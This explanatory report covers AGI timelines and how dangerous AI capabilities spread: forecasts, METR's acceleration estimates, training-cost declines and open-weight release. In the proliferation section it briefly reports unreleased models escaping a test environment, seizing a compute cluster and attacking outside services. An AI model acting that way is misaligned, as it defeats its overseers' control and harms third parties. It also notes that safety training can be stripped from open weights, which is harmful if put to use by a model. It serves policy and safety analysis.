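# AGI timelines and the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

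## What do "timeline" and "proliferation" mean here?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and nobody knows when one will succeed. The date affects safety in two opposing ways. If AGI arrives soon, governments and researchers will have had little time to prepare. If it arrives later, they will have had more time, but existing AI will also have become cheaper. Dangerous abilities that only a few well-guarded companies once had may by then run on ordinary computers, in the hands of people nobody is watching.

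Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, much as today, few governments and few industries outside software have adopted AI in earnest, and no binding international agreement covers the most powerful systems. By 2035, AI at the early-2026 level or better has had most of a decade to spread. Officials may have better tools by then, but propagandists have them too, and the biological risk may be higher. In this picture, the extra years bring both preparation and spread. Whether they must bring both is less obvious, and the argument is hard to follow without fixed definitions of its terms.

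### AGI, timelines and takeoff

Definitions of "AGI" differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower bar, which is to match the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. It scores AI models on ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth a tenth of the total, using the kind of tasks psychologists give to people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

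Newer models have scored higher, but the unevenness matters because a system can be far from AGI on such a scale and still be very good at one dangerous thing.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not measuring specialised, economically valuable know-how. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, requires much more: AI that could readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks, with enough copies running to replace everyone who does them. Two forecasters could agree about everything that will happen and still give dates years apart, because one means AI that matches an educated adult and the other means AI that can do the cognitive work of the whole economy. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most of the popular definitions, partly because human cognition is not really general, and partly because a definition barely counts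 as one if nobody can measure it. That complaint is fair, but a rough target is still usable if every date comes with its definition.

A timeline is the time from now until a stated AI capability first exists. AGI is one such capability. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, uses another, called Automated Coder. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes this milestone as the point at which AI companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The timeline to Automated Coder is presumably shorter than the timeline to AGI. The timeline to AI that can talk a novice through an attack on a power grid could be shorter than both.

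Takeoff speed is a separate quantity that measures how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Ajeya Cotra describes the range of opinion in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. On the fast view, AI that can do all of AI research improves itself into something vastly superhuman within months, and then needs only months, weeks or even days to invent technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical side of its own production, the factories and the chips, so the same progress takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks by economic value, to the point when it can readily do 100%.

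Two people can therefore expect AGI in the same year and disagree completely about what happens the year after. Still, later AGI tends to go with slower takeoff. Forethought argues that if each improvement in AI takes a lot of effort and resources to find, AGI will come later and takeoff will be slower. Cotra also notes that people with the shortest timelines are disproportionately forecasting a milder version of AGI, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is.

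### The frontier and what spreads behind it

The frontier is the most capable AI in existence at a given moment, whether or not the public can use it. According to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, AI companies appear to run their best models internally for weeks to months before release (*Should we pace AI self-improvement*). The frontier moves as AI improves. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 but not by 2025, because more capable models had been built.

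An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its R1 model in January 2025. A company that keeps the weights and lets customers send requests over the internet can watch for abuse, fix faults and cut people off, but it can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Bengio and colleagues describe how a malicious user can retrain such a model to undo its safety training, or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops casual users, but determined ones will find another copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the management of such misuse as a shared international interest because, after release, the risk crosses borders and nobody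 can reverse it.

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more actors, including ones that nobody supervises. It can happen through open release or theft of a company's private weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. It can also happen without either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) illustrates this with three developers with different budgets and an unnamed "Capability X". The richest developer can afford to train a model with Capability X first. As training methods improve, the same result needs less computation, so a developer with a moderate budget gets there next, and the poorest follows later. The poorest developer is still behind at that point, because the richer ones have moved on to something substantially better.

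### Three ways for AI to be slower

People who expect or want slower AI progress can mean different things. AGI may be technically harder than it looks, and so arrive later without anyone choosing to delay it. The whole frontier may advance more slowly, as it would if funding for AI declined, an example Katja Grace gives in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Or the leading developers may hold back on purpose, which people in the field now call pacing.

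A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose frontier models reach the power-grid capability in 2027, an open-weight model matches them in 2029, and AGI arrives in 2030. The capability is then openly available for one year before AGI exists.

Now suppose only AGI is harder, and it arrives in 2040. Progress in hacking continues as before, so the grid capability still becomes openly available in 2029, and the gap between that and AGI grows from one year to eleven. Suppose instead that all frontier progress has run at half speed since 2026, so the grid capability appears in 2028 and AGI in 2034. If open-weight developers are still two years behind, the capability is openly available for four years before AGI. If their lag doubles too, it is available for two years before AGI.

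Deliberate restraint is the hardest case to work out, because its effect depends on where followers get their progress. Suppose the leading companies stop for two years just short of the grid capability and reach it in 2029. Followers who do their own research also reach it in 2029, so the two years of warning are lost. But followers who depend on the leaders will be delayed too, perhaps by the full two years. The AI Futures Project stresses this dependence in the case of China. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have worse algorithms to steal and weaker models to distil, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs.

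In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, distinguishes individual from collective restraint. A company that is ahead can "burn" its lead by spending the extra months on safety, but only until its rivals catch up. Collective restraint binds the rivals as well, through regulation or a treaty. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for this kind of restraint, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing belief among employees that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to rivals.

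Pacing can even be designed to speed up the spread of existing AI. Fist and Khan, who complain that the word "pacing" is vague, want any such policy to shift talent and computing power from the riskiest automated research to getting today's AI more widely used. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would have companies spend a minimum share of their computing power, for example 70%, on serving outside customers. This would slow the frontier while giving more people access to AI, but companies could still supervise those customers, so it is very different from publishing the weights.

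### Ever less uranium

A timeline is about when the best AI in the world will first reach some capability, and proliferation is about how that capability spreads afterwards. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, divides policies in the same way. Some policies target the frontier, wherever it is. For example, a government that wants to know how close AGI is can watch the few developers with the largest computing clusters. This remains manageable because training the very best model keeps getting more expensive. Other policies target a fixed capability, such as being able to guide a beginner through attacking the US power grid or making smallpox at home. Once somebody has reached a given capability, reaching it again gets cheaper every year.

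Toner asks the reader to imagine that technical advances kept reducing how much uranium a small bomb needs and how highly it must be enriched. At first inspectors could keep tracking large stocks and advanced enrichment plants, as they do now. Later they would have to track smaller and smaller quantities, and eventually they would be investigating anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspection regime would become more intrusive and less effective. This has not happened with nuclear weapons. With AI, Toner writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. If anything, the comparison understates how hard AI is to control, because AI models, unlike uranium, can be copied.

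A policy can make sense against one target and be useless against the other. For example, export controls on advanced chips will not stop someone from putting eight of them in a basement, but they might well limit how many countries can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier cluster may contain.

One objection is that the frontier is what counts even for misuse, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers who have last year's. Toner partly accepts this, and makes such defense one part of preparing during the "adaptation buffer", her name for the period between clear warning of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. The objection is stronger for software than for disease. Defenders can use a new model to find and patch flaws in a program before attackers get the model, but Fist and Khan think this kind of patching looks much harder in biology.

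Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to the dangers posed by machines more capable than themselves.

### Who gains the capability, and what could go wrong

"More actors" can mean rival states, rival companies, or small groups and individuals, including terrorists. A rival state can build its own clusters and use professional spies to steal another developer's model weights. A rival company wants customers, has a reputation to protect, and can be taken to court. Small groups and individuals can't train a frontier model, so they have to wait until someone publishes a capable one or the cost of training falls. Fixed-capability policies mostly concern this last group, while frontier policies mostly concern states and companies.

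The dangers also vary. Misuse means that someone deliberately uses AI to do harm. The usual fear is that they will create a pathogen, and Fist and Khan point to research in which current models designed working viral genomes. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. An early, limited version of this happened in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Concentration of power means that one company, government or small group gains so much power from AI that nobody else can check it.

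Wider spread makes misuse more likely. If each holder of a capability has a one in 10,000 chance of trying to use it for mass harm in a given year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one attempt that year is about 0.1% with ten holders and about 63% with ten thousand. These numbers are made up, an attempt may fail, and some of the ten thousand will be working on defences. Even so, a precaution that is adequate when ten companies hold a capability can be useless once the public can download it.

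The risk of losing control depends more on how many developers are near the frontier than on how many people have an old model. Companies under competitive pressure may underfund monitoring to spend more on capabilities. Open weights reduce the risk of losing control a little because more outside researchers can examine a model for flaws, though Bengio and colleagues add that anyone who builds on the model inherits its flaws.

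Spreading AI capabilities can do the most good by reducing the concentration of power. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. Conversely, stopping proliferation by force can concentrate power. Carlsmith worries that international restraint will tend to merge AI development into a single project, or rely on one dominant country to police everybody else. It also matters who gains the capabilities. Forethought thinks extreme concentration of power is the bigger worry if AGI comes soon, and the influence of authoritarian governments is the bigger worry if it comes late, since China has more time to catch up. The group weakly expects wider spread before AGI to do more good than harm. That judgement depends a good deal on biology, because the same models could help more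 people make weapons and help others build defences, and nobody yet knows which will happen faster.

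## When do forecasters expect AGI and the dangerous capabilities before it?

Forecasts made in 2026 of when AI will outperform skilled professionals range from about 2028 to 2050. The early dates rely heavily on new evidence, mostly from one company, that AI is already speeding up AI research. Narrower capabilities can arrive much sooner. In 2025, AI reached a capability in biology that most forecasters had expected after 2030.

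### The latest forecasts

The AI Futures Project brought its dates sharply forward on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. This is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

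They reached the 2027 date by several routes:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
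| Extend the research speed-up that comes with each extra point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming software progress can feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the speed-up now estimated at Anthropic | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use the same evaluator's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. An error in that estimate would make several rows wrong at once. Most of the simple extrapolations could also be too slow, because they leave out any further acceleration as AI improves.

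The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put that takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later revised the figure to about 75%. In spring 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder, its software-engineering milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

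*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the method the group had come to favour by August. They estimate how many times as fast software engineers work with AI, subtract one to get the extra speed, and work out how long the extra takes to double. If AI makes engineers three times as fast, the extra is two; one doubling later it is four, and engineers are five times as fast. This method shortened the group's timelines only slightly. Even Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

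In November, the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

A much larger gap separates these groups from the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). In April and May, the institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Without that assumption the medians could only be later, since some panelists may think it will happen after 2100 or never.

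Metaculus, a platform where anyone can submit forecasts, uses another definition of AGI. Its best-known AGI question requires a system to pass a long Turing test, pass several knowledge and coding tests, and assemble a model car with a robot. In 2020, forecasters typically expected this to be roughly fifty years away. By the end of 2024, the median forecast was about 2031.

### Why the dates are decades apart

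Differences in definition explain less of the gap between the forecasts than one might expect. The AI Futures Project expects AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks about twenty years before the institute expects AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional, even though the first is more impressive. The institute's requirement that AI do this in every occupation may matter more, since a single occupation where AI lags is enough to delay the milestone.

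People also seem to give later dates when asked about occupations rather than tasks. In the 2023 survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave a 50% chance only by 2116. Since an occupation is made of tasks, it is hard to see how both answers could be right.

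The survey's timing also matters, because the institute polled its panel half a year before the latest evidence on AI research came out. But Kokotajlo already expected Automated Coder in mid-2028 that spring, so the two camps were far apart before that evidence was published. The AI Futures Project also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, while a forecaster who is simply asked for a date has to allow for delays from laws, treaties and wars.

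Most of the disagreement probably comes from different views on whether AI will speed up its own development. Suppose that at the end of 2026, AGI is twenty years away at the pace of the early 2020s. If that pace holds, AGI arrives at the end of 2046. If the pace immediately doubles and stays there, AGI arrives at the end of 2036. If the pace immediately doubles and then doubles again each year, the first three years bring fourteen years' worth of progress, and AGI arrives in the spring of 2030. Two forecasters could therefore agree about how good AI is today and how much better it has to get, and still be more than sixteen years apart.

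### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence that this has started is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

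The main published measurement of changes in the pace of AI progress uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests into one number. The scores of Anthropic's best models, including unreleased ones, rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR puts the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, either because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

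Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably helped at the start. The AI Futures Project used this to estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which is added to the original pace of 1.

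The public has reasonable evidence that Anthropic sped up, but has to trust METR about why. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and METR reports that it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason was that this information could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR adds that some of it had several plausible interpretations.

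One sceptic, nostalgebraist, suggests a simpler explanation, that Anthropic may have got a one-time boost from training models to reason at length before answering, a year or so after OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score in the world on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public index on which Anthropic's is modelled, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Developers began this kind of training around that time, and coding agents were too weak to have caused the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) responds to METR's assessment by pointing out that OpenAI's models accounted for the 2024 acceleration and that Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025.

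This is a good objection, and the public data can't settle it. METR has seen more than its critics, but it agrees that AI was not the only cause in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. They do not rule out nostalgebraist's version, in which progress doubles in speed and stays there. During 2027, the line should stay roughly straight if better training was the cause and keep getting steeper if AI is.

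### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if METR's assessment is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. She is employed at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

AI capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Researchers improve only the software. If software and computing power used to contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to make overall progress twice as fast. If software used to contribute two thirds of progress, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

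Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI does not give them more of it. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes even more labour. Cotra estimates about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

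Cotra compares ten times the labour to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to having ten times as many staff. If better AI speeds the researchers up further, and they use the extra time to make better AI, her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

The same argument includes two factors that could prevent this. If experiments matter more than the simple model assumes, faster thinking will leave researchers waiting for computers. If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, a tenfold speed-up today will help much less next year. Anthropic redacted METR's findings on bottlenecks, among other things. METR did report that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

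### OpenAI's loss data

METR's other November analysis concerns OpenAI and a measurement called pretraining loss. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict text, before they teach it to answer questions or write code on request. The loss is how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that the company hopes developers will use such figures to agree on limits, and accepted that publishing them would show competitors where it stands.

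Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

The sevenfold figure does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which adds Anthropic's own loss curve, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss does not reflect the later training in which models learn to solve science problems and write software. The broader indexes do not show the same break for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's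 tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

The break itself also has an ordinary explanation. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. A company that fixes its problems, applies a backlog of human ideas and uses saved computing power would produce a break like this without much help from AI. This seems at least as likely as an AI-driven explosion, because the backlog would explain both the size of the change and its date. If this explanation is right, the loss should soon start falling more slowly again.

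Both companies sped up, but at different times and on different measures. Anthropic's acceleration is the better evidence for short timelines because METR looked for its cause inside the company.

### Who has been right so far?

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

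The optimists did less well in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It had settled five famous predictions by September 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed, as did Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code.

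The two records are compatible. The Ledger picks the most prominent predictions and marks each one as a hit or a miss, so an event that comes nine months late counts the same as one that never comes. Todd looks at how late the event was. Lateness is the more useful measure for someone deciding when to have safeguards ready, and by that measure the superforecasters' forecast of 2047 deserves less weight than their reputation suggests. But 18 months is a short test, and someone who is right about the next year of progress in software can still be wrong about when AI will master every office job.

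### Dangerous capabilities before AGI

Automated AI research is a dangerous capability because it could take AI far beyond human level before anyone has learned to control it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this capability, which the company crosses when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra notes. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, the company wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what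 it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Outside forecasters did not expect a speed-up this large. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In August, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the group now believes had happened by November. Anthropic's own estimate of at least 1.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, was the closest, and company insiders were also the closest in Todd's comparison.

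The clearest test of a forecast about misuse comes from biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of both groups expected that it would be after 2030 when an AI model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in laboratory experiments. The institute then worked with SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, to compare human teams with current models. They found that OpenAI's o3 had apparently reached that level in April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than most had forecast.

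The test measures written advice. Making a virus also requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill, so a model that passes the test may not enable a beginner to make one. Still, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% once AI could match the virologists on the test.

Nobody can yet say whether those percentages were right. At 1.5% a year, such an epidemic would happen about once in 67 years, so a few years without one are almost no evidence either way. But the median forecast for when models would gain the ability was years too late. A government that had planned its biological safeguards around that forecast would have aimed to have them ready in the early 2030s. By then, frontier models would have had the ability for five years or more, and open-weight models might have it too.

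## Why does an AI capability become cheaper and spread after it first appears?

After one company builds a model with a new capability, others can make their own or get hold of the original. Making one gets cheaper every year as training methods and chips improve. It also gets easier when researchers publish their methods or change employers, and when other developers can train on the original model's answers. Others can get hold of the original only if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

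### The falling cost of training

If a training run costs C₀ today, reaching the same performance t years later costs about

C(t) = C₀ / (a × h)^t

Here a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and h is the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar. If a is 6, developers need a sixth as much computation each year to get an equally good model. If h is 1.4, each dollar buys 40% more computation each year. A run that first cost $1 billion then gets cheaper like this:

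| Years later | Better algorithms only (a = 6) | Better algorithms and chips (a = 6, h = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $167 million | $119 million |
| 2 | $28 million | $14 million |
| 3 | $4.6 million | $1.7 million |

So a small start-up can afford a training run that only a handful of companies could afford three years earlier. These figures cover only the computation for one successful run, not salaries, data or failed experiments.

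The value of h is fairly well established. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) puts it at about 1.35, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives an average of about 1.5 over six decades. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, cites a finding that the performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubles roughly every two years, or grows about 1.4 times a year.

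The value of a is much harder to pin down, and it matters more. Older examples suggest that it was once well below 6. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown, training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms and chips together therefore cut the cost by a factor of about 3.8 a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which is a factor of about 3.2 a year. If chips contributed a factor of 1.4 a year in both cases, a was between 2 and 3.

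### How good is the sixfold estimate?

The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability, and assumed that

capability = k × log(training computation) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared smaller and larger models within the same family of Meta's Llama models, since Meta had trained each family in the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from computation alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much of it.

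The weak point is k, which is estimated from three families of four models each. The Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20 times. Including statistical error, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the people behind that estimate later gave a higher best guess of about 10 times a year. He put an 80% chance on the true figure being between 2 and 50. Unlike most earlier figures, this one is meant to include the later stages of training, where developers teach models to reason.

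None of these estimates quite measures the rate that matters for the spread of capabilities, which is how quickly followers can reach an existing level with less computation. AGI forecasters instead want to know how much algorithmic progress improves the best model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the rate for followers by finding, for each level of capability, the models that reached it with less computation than any before them. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 a year for the median level, and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average.

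The estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from 2 times a year to about 30,000, depending on the capability level. A critic in the comments took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. He added that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to use. The author expected 20 times a year overall, lower than the figure in the title. By the end of the exchange, the critic forecast a roughly 13-fold fall at one level over the next year, which the author also thought quite likely.

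At the low end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated gains of about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023 by combining the gains from individual inventions. The table shows what each estimate would mean for the $1 billion run if h is 1.4 and a stays constant.

| Estimate | Yearly gain (a) | Time until the run costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
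| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 4.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1.7 years |
| *Catch-Up*, median level | 16 | 1.5 years |
| *Catch-Up*, weighted average | 60 | 1.0 years |

The highest estimate of a is almost thirty times the lowest, but the delays differ only by a factor of about four. A government that wants to know how long a $1 billion capability will stay out of reach of people with $10 million can reasonably plan for one to four years.

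Six is a sensible middle value, though it may be too low for the past year or two. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have recently contributed more to AI progress than extra computing power. He adds that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training computation have typically been too high. Outsiders who rely on these estimates will tend to underestimate recent efficiency gains.

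If the cost kept falling 8.4-fold a year, the $1 billion run would cost about $3,000 after six years, roughly the price of a gaming computer. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly warns that if algorithms keep improving, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. But the formula is least reliable for the last part of that fall in cost, because small training runs may gain less from better algorithms than large ones do.

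### Do small developers gain as much?

Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements they could test from a small modern model, one at a time, they found that those improvements together made it less than 10 times more efficient.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch, around 2017, from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. In the team's experiments, it was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to a run of about 10^22 operations, which was on trend for a notable model in 2023 but far below the largest, gives a total gain of about 3,360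 times since 2012. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. For a very small training run, the total gain over that period could be only about 20 times, less than the gain from better chips.

If better algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, the yearly savings factor from algorithms would shrink as the run gets cheaper. In the first year they would be applied to a $1 billion run, but by the third year to a much smaller one. If they cut the cost by factors of 6, 3 and 3 instead of 6 every year, the run would cost $19 million after three years instead of $4.6 million, before counting better chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large runs and describes an extreme version in which better algorithms do nothing for developers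 who lack the computing power to exploit them.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The team's largest model had only 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues wanted to test whether efficiency depends on size but had too few models.

Small models have also improved quickly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the computation needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell 50-fold in about two years, or about 7-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

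These findings are consistent if small models improved mostly because of better data, which Gundlach's team did not test. Epoch AI's post argues that better data may explain most of the measured progress. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the pages heavily and add text written by other models, much of it aimed at the tasks they care about. If better data is the main cause, the gains do reach small developers, but only those who can get the data.

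### How methods leave a company

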